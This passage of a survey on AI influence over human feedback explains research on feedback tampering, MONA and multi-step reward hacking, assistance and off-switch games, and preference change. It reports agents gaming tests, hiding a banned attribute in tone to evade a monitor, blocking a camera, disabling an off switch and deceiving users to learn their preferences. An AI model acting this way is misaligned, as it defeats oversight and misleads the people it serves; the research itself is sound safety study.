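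The experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, and the agent can move the blocks to give itself a better score. The table shows how often each agent tampered and how many points it really earned.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
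| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, one step at a time | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval one step at a time. Decoupling reduced tampering further, to the rate for an agent whose reward didn't depend on the blocks. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered the rate from 26% to 12%. The detector worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

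The approval in these experiments came from a neural network trained on the true rewards. The agent's actions did not change how the network assigned approval, so the results show that decoupling can protect the channel that carries a judgement, but not that it can stop an agent from influencing whoever makes the judgement.

### How far ahead the AI looks

Without decoupling, the one-step agent tampered when it came across the blocks while collecting apples, but it did not go out of its way to reach them. Designers might therefore shorten the optimisation horizon, the number of steps over which the AI adds up its reward, to try to prevent most influence. Carroll and colleagues identify three ways the horizon affects influence, and not all of them favour a shorter one.

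A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's mind, an AI trained to maximise reward over five cannot learn to do it. A longer horizon also gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh any initial loss of reward. Converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist, for example, produces a net gain only over three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, influence is optimal over a sufficiently long horizon.

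The remaining effect favours longer horizons, because some influence raises reward immediately and lowers it only later. The researchers' example is clickbait, which attracts attention now but makes users distrust future recommendations. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary article earns 5 points from a trusting user and clickbait earns 8. After one piece of clickbait, the user permanently loses trust, and an ordinary article then earns 1 point and clickbait 2.

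A system with a one-step horizon always shows clickbait, which earns 8 + 9 × 2 = 26 over ten steps. A system with a two-step horizon shows an ordinary article first, because that would earn 5 + 8 = 13 over two steps, while starting with clickbait would earn 8 + 2 = 10. If it replans at every step, the comparison stays the same, so it keeps showing ordinary articles and earns 50 over the ten steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

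The user's disillusionment does not increase the one-step system's reward, so it is a side effect by the causal diagram test. Carroll and colleagues still count it as an incentive for influence, because the best one-step policy changes the user in a way that inaction would not. The distinction makes little difference to the user, since the objective selects clickbait either way.

Shortening the horizon also doesn't remove the reward for influence that works within a single step, such as flattery that improves the rating of the same reply. And it makes the AI less capable, since a system that ignores the future can't learn for itself to do groundwork that brings benefits later.

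### Borrowing a supervisor's foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to recover some of that capability. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The AI learns from one step at a time, but a supervisor who thinks further ahead tells it how useful each step is likely to be. With r for the immediate reward and A for the supervisor's approval, the two quantities that training maximises at step i are:

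Ordinary training: r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T

MONA: r_i + A_i

The approval A_i is the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and it must not depend on the action's actual later effects. The AI can still learn a long plan, but only if the supervisor sees how each step helps. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that the AI then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to make the supervisor think well of its current action.

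MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an AI gets a high score in a way its designers would not want and needs at least two steps to do so. The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, giving both methods the same reward at each step.

In the first task, a language model turned a programming request into ten test cases and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid and correct tests and for the share of them that its code passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then passed them with code that didn't solve the problem. It had made its assignment easier, like the assistant that prompts its user for an easy errand. Under MONA, the model got no credit at the test-writing step for how easily its code would pass later. It earned less of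 the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to behave as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected the learning in subtle ways.

In the second task, a model removed an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decided on the loan using only its rewritten version. The researchers invented data in which the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model avoided the penalties but conveyed nationality through its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. This model's performance fell sharply when the researchers switched only the nationality on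 an application. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality, and the switch did not affect it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone.

In the third task, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera first could push in two boxes and score twice. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for the neural-network version, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent cheated 0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. In a simpler version, the researchers varied the horizon and added errors to the supervisor's foresight. Longer horizons made cheating more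 likely. With poorer foresight, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

### What MONA gives up

MONA prevents an AI from learning plans its supervisor doesn't understand, whether harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move that the program AlphaGo made in 2016 against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a mistake and only later recognised it as brilliant, so a supervisor would probably not have approved it in advance. Preventing such a move would be a pure loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but when a task's reward is imperfect, nobody can easily tell whether a baffling plan is brilliant or a way of cheating. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better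 monitoring first.

The model could also still cheat within a single step. In the programming task, it could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers can shrink the steps until a supervisor can judge each one, but a very capable AI might do serious harm in a short step. MONA also removes only the incentive that this stage of training would create, so a model that already tends to manipulate people may continue to do so.

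How well this works also depends on where the approval comes from. In one variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used that decision as the approval. The model writing the summaries learned to steer the frozen model through its tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a human supervisor could be steered too. If approval depends on how well the supervisor completes the task in a realistic simulation, the AI gains by nudging the supervisor towards actions that complete a reward hack. They consider it safer for supervisors to predict how useful an action will be without seeing its results. If approval instead reproduces the rewards that actually follow, MONA becomes ordinary training.

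In practice, designers would probably have to train a model to imitate the supervisor. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this on the camera task, using simple classifiers to estimate whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most configurations only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may reflect poor training rather than good supervision.

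## Treating human behaviour as evidence about a fixed preference

Stuart Russell proposes basing an AI's objective on what a person already wants, rather than on the person's approval, which the AI can influence. This latent preference is held constant, and the person's approval, instructions and choices are only partial evidence of it.

Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, bases this design on three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He adds that the uncertainty matters only while more evidence can arrive. An AI that could never learn more might as well maximise the average of all the objectives it considers possible, which is itself a fixed objective.

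### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game:

1. Chance determines the starting state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The person sees θ, but the robot knows only how probable each value is.
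2. At each step, both players see the current state s and choose actions, a_H for the person and a_R for the robot.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).
4. The world moves to a new state, each player sees what the other did, and the next step begins.

Neither player can change θ. The robot's policy can depend only on the states and actions the robot has seen, so it has to infer θ from what the person does.

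Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. In an assistance game, people can gain by teaching the robot. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

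Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that expects people to behave this way learns only that θ is probably above 0.5. If it initially considered all values of θ equally likely, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, their own output is worth 0.04 less, but a robot that takes this as a sign that they value the two almost equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's behaviour therefore depends on how the robot will interpret it, even though θ stays the same.

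Such games are hard to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that needs exponentially less computation and also works for people who are not perfectly rational. In the larger games they solved with it, the simulated person taught the robot, and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

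### Why biased evidence does not pay

Suppose an assistant is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The user knows which value is correct. If the assistant asks, gets an honest answer and acts only on a "yes", the expected value to the user is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The assistant could also press the user so hard that they say "yes" whatever they prefer. An assistant rewarded for hearing "yes" would do so. But for an assistant that aims at the latent preference, a forced "yes" is no evidence about that preference, so its belief stays at 0.6 and the expected score from acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Gentler pressure might get a "yes" from only half the users who would otherwise have said "no". The assistant would then hear "yes" 80% of the time, the action would be good in 75% of those cases, and the expected score would be 0.8 ×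 (7.5 − 2.5) = 4.

The general reason is that an AI with an honest answer could always distort it afterwards and act on the distorted version. With honest evidence, the AI can therefore do everything it could do with distorted evidence, and usually more. This argument holds only if the AI knows how its behaviour affects the answers and interprets them accordingly.

Everitt and colleagues call the design direct learning. It is uninfluenceable in the sense defined earlier. As with other constants, the AI's only reason to influence what people tell it is to make the information more revealing, provided that three conditions hold:

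- What people tell the AI affects the world only through the AI's own actions.
- It carries information about their preferences but not about how the world works.
- It does not itself enter the reward.

The first condition often fails in ordinary life. If a user describes the kitchen they want to both an assistant and a builder, the assistant may gain by changing the description even when it already knows what the user wants, because the builder will act on the user's words. The condition also fails with an off switch, since pressing the switch changes what happens.

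### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. With the numbers above, acting yields 2 and switching off yields 0. Deferring to a well-informed person yields 6, because the person allows the action only when it is good.

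"The Off-Switch Game" proves that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result depends on the robot treating a press of the switch as evidence about the action's value. If it instead treated a press as a random event unrelated to that value, and expected to be left running with probability q, deferring would yield 2q, which is never more than the 2 it gets by acting.

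People make mistakes, however. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and let e be the chance that the person makes the wrong decision. Acting yields 20p − 10 and deferring yields 10p − 10e, so deferring is better than acting only if

1 − p > e

In other words, the robot defers if it is more likely to be wrong than the person is.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
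|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people err more often when less is at stake. Under this model, a person who gets a ten-point decision wrong 10% of the time gets a one-point decision wrong about 45% of the time. If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

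σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here "slope" is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and a correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the value that corrections would lose if they were random. The first term is the value gained because they are not random, and it shrinks as the robot becomes more certain.

Sometimes a machine should not defer, as in the researchers' example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Making a robot doubt everything to secure its deference would also make it less useful. In the researchers' simulations, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced their usefulness more sharply when they had more actions to choose from.

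### Fully updated deference

An objection associated with Yudkowsky starts from the bottom row of the table. Once the AI is sure that the action is worth +10, deferring to a perfect person gains nothing, and deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time loses a point on average. An AI that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to let them stop it, which *updated deference* calls the problem of "fully updated deference".

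The problem can also arise long before the robot is sure. Suppose that at p = 0.6 the robot has a fourth option, which is to disable the switch, learn what the person wants by watching them, and then act only if the action is good. If watching is reliable and has no downside, this option yields 6. Deferring to the person who errs 10% of the time yields 5, so the robot disables the switch. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the person's decision about the switch is the only source of information, but they acknowledge that a robot with other sources may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those, and then decide.

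The AI defers to people because it thinks their actions reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal from those actions. If designers tried to preserve deference by making the AI believe that it couldn't learn any more by watching, it would have no reason to defer. It would then maximise an average over the goals it still considers possible, which is the fixed objective that Russell wanted to avoid.

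None of this gives the AI a reason to change what the person wants, though the AI may have a reason to change what they do, for example by persuading them that the switch is unnecessary.

If the AI has learned the right preference, overriding a mistaken press is good for the person by their own standard. The objection matters most when the AI has learned the wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI has a reason to learn that one human preference, but it can do so without keeping people in charge. It can ask them their favourite colour and then carry on against their will.

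### Russell's reply

Russell replied in the same article that an AI could become certain of such a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a probability of zero from the start. An AI that starts with a broad range of possibilities will gradually converge, and while it is uncertain, it will act cautiously and ask permission. If the designers did exclude the true goal but included one whose pursuit gave people 99.9% of the achievable benefit, people would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

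He also applied the off-switch theorem to the plan of observing people first. Continuing to observe is an action like any other, so the AI should announce it and let people object unless it is certain they would allow it. He sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule people currently know how to write would lead the AI to an average goal far from human values.

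Astral Codex Ten says the central question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's answer about observation works if people rarely make mistakes. With a person who never errs, disabling the switch and watching yields 6, the same as deferring. With a 10% error rate, it yields one point more than deferring. Russell's 99.9% figure describes the outcome of pursuing the learned goal, and someone would have to show that a real system achieves it. A reward function can match a person's preferences in nearly every familiar situation and still give its highest score to an unfamiliar one that the person would hate.

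The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone can build such an AI. Yudkowsky said that nobody knows how to make a deep-learning system pursue something hidden behind its data. Russell answered that this is a limitation of deep learning, and that future systems might combine it with more programmable methods. He also rejected the complaint that learning preferences only moves the difficulty up a level. He compared learning preferences to writing a procedure for square roots instead of guessing each one. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress towards an AI with the right goal, but he did not think it was progress towards one that people could switch off if its designers had made a mistake.

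### Getting from behaviour to preferences

To infer θ, the AI needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each behaviour for each possible preference. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in their model, the AI can't learn this rule from data, because nobody observes the true preference or the reward that depends on it. The designers have to supply the rule. The counterfactual approach avoids this difficulty, because an AI can observe how people update a reward function.

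A common rule is noisy rationality, under which people are more likely to choose an option the more they prefer it. This handles random slips but not systematic mistakes. If someone trying to give up smoking takes the cigarette nine times out of ten, the rule implies that they prefer smoking, because it always treats the more frequent of two choices as the preferred one. The rule also doesn't cover evidence the AI has tampered with. Everitt and colleagues note that corrupted data need not look like the behaviour of even a noisily rational person.

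In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes. A smoker might like smoking and choose well, dislike it and reliably choose the opposite of what they want, or have no preference and smoke from habit. Each account pairs a preference with a way of making decisions, and all three can predict exactly the same behaviour. More observations of the same kind won't identify the right account, and neither will choosing the simplest one, because the absurd pairs can be about as simple as the sensible one.

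People have assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they go wrong, so they don't usually conclude that a smoker is perfectly irrational. Designers can give an AI similar assumptions and use several kinds of evidence, such as what the smoker says about quitting. But they then have to decide how much weight to give the smoker's words relative to the smoker's actions, which the data don't determine. Astral Codex Ten similarly asks whether a writer who spends a day writing and deleting an article while cursing the keyboard has revealed a preference for doing so.

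Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour can be ambiguous about what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes an "inference ceiling" for an AI that assumes people act as though the AI weren't there. Suppose a person who wants tea will always fill the kettle, while a person who wants any hot drink is equally likely to fill the kettle or start the coffee machine. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, seeing the person fill the kettle raises the probability of tea to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. Making the person more rational doesn't raise it further, because filling the kettle is a good choice under both goals. The person can get past the ceiling by teaching the AI, but only if the AI expects to be taught.

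All these difficulties concern a preference that stays still. θ is static by definition, and Russell lists changing preferences among the open problems.

### When the AI has the wrong model of people

If the assistant's likelihood is wrong, it can again expect to gain from pressuring users. Suppose the earlier assistant, whose action is good with probability 0.6, believes that relaxed users answer correctly 80% of the time and that users under pressure always tell the truth. It expects 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 10 = 4 from asking a relaxed user and 6 from asking a pressured one, so it applies pressure. If users under pressure actually always say "yes", the assistant always acts and gets 2 on average.

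The assistant aims at the user's latent preference and never tries to deceive itself, but it harms the user because it misunderstands what their answers mean. This misunderstanding would also be hard to correct from experience, since every "yes" looks truthful and the assistant never sees the real reward.

An AI assistant might also predict people's behaviour with one model and interpret it with another. A learned model could correctly predict that pressure always produces a "yes", while a rule the designers wrote treats every "yes" as proof that the action is good. The assistant would then expect 10 from pressure and 6 from an honest question. It can choose its estimate of the preference, much as the child in the earlier example could choose a career.

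*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a related failure in which the AI's reward function contains a programming error. The human preference takes one of two equally likely values. A risky action is worth 2 under one value and −50 under the other, while a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI score the −50 as +54. A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because it scores that action as either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. It therefore loses 50 points in 5% of all games. That lowers the average over all games by 2.5 points, while the other 95% of games can add at most 1.9.

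Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI expects to do better by ignoring it. If the designers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any AI that disobeys, which yields an average of 0.9. But the problem returns if the AI can avoid situations where the command works. Carey explains that the earlier theorems assume the AI draws correct conclusions about θ from its evidence, and a serious programming error breaks that assumption. He recommends a small shutdown module that designers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

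Designers could let the AI act alone only after it has accurately predicted people's choices for a while. Carey shows how this test can fail. Suppose an AI represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It correctly predicts that the person will take that action every time, passes the test, and then always performs the bad version.

### Hiding information from the person

An AI with a correct model of the person and the right objective may still have a reason to control what the person sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games where neither player sees everything. They say an assistant interferes with a person's observations if it takes an action that gives the person less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

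Interference is not always useful. In one example, an assistant installs software with error messages switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without messages, running it would yield −0.5 on average, so the person skips it and gets 0. If the assistant switches the messages on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere to get the best possible result.

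An assistant may need to hide information from a person when it knows something they don't. In one example, the person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. It can't tell the person this, so it removes the incompatible versions from the list. The person then chooses a version that works without needing to know that any were removed. The assistant would not need to do this if it could message the person freely and without limit. The researchers still expect the problem to matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

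Whether this counts as hiding information also depends on what the person knows. Someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. The researchers prove that at least one best pair of policies always avoids interference in this broader sense. They also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy, as few users of a real assistant do, can form accurate beliefs about how likely each state of the world is, although interference leaves them less certain.

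Human error can give the assistant a reason to interfere even if neither player has private information. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. A person who reads the summary compares an expected 4 with 0, while a person who reads the manual compares either 1 or 7 with 0. A noisily rational person makes more errors when the difference is small, so they get about 3.93 on average with the summary and about 3.86 with the manual. The assistant therefore withholds the manual.

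The researchers also simulated a choice among five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes. The person could see one attribute of every product. The assistant could see the other attribute of some products, and it could hide products from the person. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left the person only one to choose. When the person was more rational, hiding products also wasted what the person knew. An assistant with no private information had no reason to hide anything from such a person, while one with more private information did better by hiding more. These results come from one simulated game with a simple model of human choice, so they show how the incentives can work but not how strong they are with real people.

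In the most troubling case, the assistant deceives a person to learn their preference. The person is choosing between two computers to run a job. They care a great deal about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. Both available computers have ordinary processors, so a choice made with accurate information would reveal only the preferred brand. The assistant therefore makes one look like a graphics machine, watches which the person picks, and uses that choice to inform later decisions. Direct learning leaves this incentive in place because the deception makes the person's behaviour more informative about their fixed preference.

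Letting the assistant send messages does not remove this reason to deceive, because only the person has the missing information. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference becomes unnecessary if both sides can freely communicate everything they know. The assistant could then ask which kind of computer the person prefers. That works for a preference about processors, but assistance games are meant for preferences that people cannot fully put into words.

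## The view that no neutral fixed preference exists

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. An assistant designed to satisfy a latent preference would try to work out what Alice really wants. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example, doubt that there is always a single answer, because Alice wants different things at different times and the assistant influences what she wants. In training, for instance, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. An objective that treats one of Alice's preferences as the constant favours it over the others, and on this view that is a moral choice. Carroll's co-authors include Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, who helped to develop assistance games.

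### A decision process with changing preferences

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person.
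- A, the actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person gives this step when their cognitive state is θ.

The AI's actions therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. The same step can receive different scores under two cognitive states, and the model doesn't specify which score to use. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total score when θ is used to score every step, including steps at which the person is in another state. A DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the AI could bring about.

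The researchers define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would infer from the person at that moment. Under this definition, reward functions change very often, because hunger, moods and false beliefs all affect what is inferred. Someone who eats breakfast and then refuses a second one may not have changed their preferences, since a fixed preference for eating when hungry explains both choices. The researchers agree that such cases should not count as real changes, but they argue that no current technique can separate preferences from everything else that affects people's evaluations. Doing so would require either a correct model of human biases or a person in ideal conditions for judging, which the philosopher Roderick Firth thought would include omniscience. A fixed preference might still exist beneath the changes, but designers who cannot identify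 it have to choose among the preferences they can observe.

### Bob and Diana

Bob's ratings of the recommender show how the ambiguity arises. For being left alone and for seeing a conspiracy theory, they are 10 and −100 in his natural state, and −100 and 100 after conversion. If the objective adds up the ratings he gives at the time, leaving him alone for H steps earns 10H, while showing him theories throughout earns

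−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

Over two steps, the totals are 20 for leaving him alone and 0 for converting him. Over three steps, they are 30 and 100, so converting him gives the higher total from the third step on.

If the natural Bob judges every step, leaving him alone earns 10H and converting him earns −100H. If the converted Bob judges every step, leaving him alone earns −100H and converting him earns 100H. No policy is best by both standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

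One objection is that the natural Bob should rate the first step much lower than −100 if he really minds becoming a conspiracy theorist for life. For conversion to lower the total rating over H steps, he would have to rate the first step below −(90H − 100), which is −800 for ten steps and −8,900 for a hundred. But the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings until conversion increased the total again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the two sets of ratings would escalate without limit. Adding the ratings together also assumes that a point means the same to both Bobs, and the ratings alone don't show that it does.

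The researchers then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike, so these people would think it gets at least one case wrong.

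Scores and probabilities are therefore not enough to tell good influence from bad. A richer model could do so, for example by recording that Bob's new opinions rest on falsehoods and Diana's do not. Carroll and colleagues accept this but expect that designers of broad systems will rarely manage to include everything that matters. Their example is social media, where any choice of content may affect a person's hobbies, travel plans and politics. The task is easier for designers of a fitness app, who have only a few kinds of influence to consider.

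### Eight choices of judge

Designers could try to avoid the problem by making θ part of the state and writing a single reward function that takes it into account. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is possible for any given objective, but somebody still has to choose the objective. In their proof, the new state contains the whole history, and the reward is zero until the end, when the AI receives the score that the objective gives to that history. The proof applies equally to an objective that rewards converting Bob, so it also helps clarify the constant-versus-variable principle by showing that a fixed formula is not enough if the human term inside it still depends on what the AI does.

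The table compares the paper's eight objectives. Derek is the man who wants to be a poet but would dislike the life.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge each step | What the objective rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Satisfying people at each moment, including by making them easier to satisfy | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Whatever the last version of the person approves of | Converts Bob even over a single step |
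| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Serving the original preferences | Causes lock-in and can push Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would probably have had at that step without the AI | Serving people as they would have developed | Ignores ways the AI could improve on that development and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, under policies that leave their preferences to develop as they would without the AI | Satisfying people without influencing them | Often permits only inaction |
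| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, ignoring all later steps | Immediate satisfaction | Shows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Serving that set | Requires a moral choice and can push people away from the chosen preferences |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable set, each with a veto | Results that no version of the person considers worse than inaction | Often permits only inaction |

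Several of these resemble existing practice. A recommender that maximises clicks over time approximately follows real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of responses, resembles final reward because people judge a response after reading it. A chatbot can then score higher by flattering its readers or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as privileged reward.

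An objective that works in one case can fail in another. An AI maximizing real-time reward converts Bob but leaves Derek alone, because Derek would be a miserable poet and give low ratings. If it maximizes initial reward instead, it protects the natural Bob but pushes Derek into poetry. A designer who tested either objective on only one of these men could easily conclude that it was safe.

### Influence that every version of the person accepts

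ParetoUD is the researchers' own attempt to allow beneficial influence without deciding which version of the person is right. It relies on a condition called "unambiguous desirability". A policy p meets this condition if, for every reachable cognitive state θ,

expected total under θ of p ≥ expected total under θ of p0

where p0 is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that nobody could improve by one version's standard without making it worse by another's. The AI cannot change the list of judges by choosing a different policy, so the human term is a constant.

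For example, suppose an AI tutor can turn a bored pupil into a keen one. While bored, the pupil rates a course of lessons at 1 and no lessons at 0. Once keen, the pupil would rate them at 8 and 0. The pupil prefers the lessons in both states, so the tutor may teach. If the bored pupil rated the lessons at −1, the tutor would have to do nothing, however highly the keen pupil would rate them.

Bob's case has the same result. Compared with doing nothing, each conspiracy theory he is shown lowers the total by 110 under the natural Bob's ratings and raises it by 200 under the converted Bob's. The loss under the natural Bob's ratings is enough to rule out even one theory, so doing nothing is the only policy left. Because Diana's numbers are the same, her trainer may never nudge her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

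The condition may become stricter as AI systems become more capable, because the list includes every cognitive state the AI could bring about. If Diana's trainer were persuasive enough to make her hate exercise permanently, that possible Diana would also have a veto, even if the trainer had no reason to create her.

The condition may also be too lenient. The AI that gets a man to drink more water by making him anxious about dehydration passes the test, because he would rather drink two units a day than one both before and after he becomes anxious. The test compares how he ranks the outcomes at each point and doesn't count the distress of becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark the policy as hard to assess.

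They conclude that designers face a trade-off between acting only when the benefit is unambiguous, which may mean doing very little, and making difficult moral judgements about what influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

Their examples are small and use invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. The examples also do not prove that no better objective exists. The analysis assumes that designers know every reachable reward function and how each action changes the person. The researchers argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the moral problem remains even with full knowledge. Several definitions also assume that a policy of inaction exists. The model cannot directly represent people's preferences about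 how they change. Alice might accept giving up her diet after thinking it over but object to an assistant talking her out of it, even if both led to the same cognitive state.

### Governing how preferences change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI will influence what people want and propose that designers govern how this happens. They published the work in workshop proceedings in February, and a version dated July 2026 presents the same work.

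Kanwal and Tran draw on psychological research to argue that preferences have several layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, and that people partly construct their preferences when they act or answer questions. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the odds are the same. A snapshot of someone's preferences may therefore depend on how the question is worded as well as when it is asked. People also tend to value an option more highly after choosing it, but according to the research Kanwal and Tran cite, this happens most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. Designers may therefore be able to record a more stable preference when a person already has a firm view.

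Under their proposal, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not cause too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person, judging by the preferences they have at the end, must not regret the result too much.
- **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences must stay within a set distance of where a baseline policy would have left them, both at each step and in total.
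- **Epistemic integrity:** the AI must not, on average, increase factual errors in beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve their options.

Reflective endorsement reintroduces a variable, because the AI helps to determine the person's final preferences. It can therefore stay within this limit by producing someone who approves. A converted Bob, for example, would not regret his conversion. Well-being is also partly variable, because it includes how far the person's preferences are satisfied, and those preferences can change.

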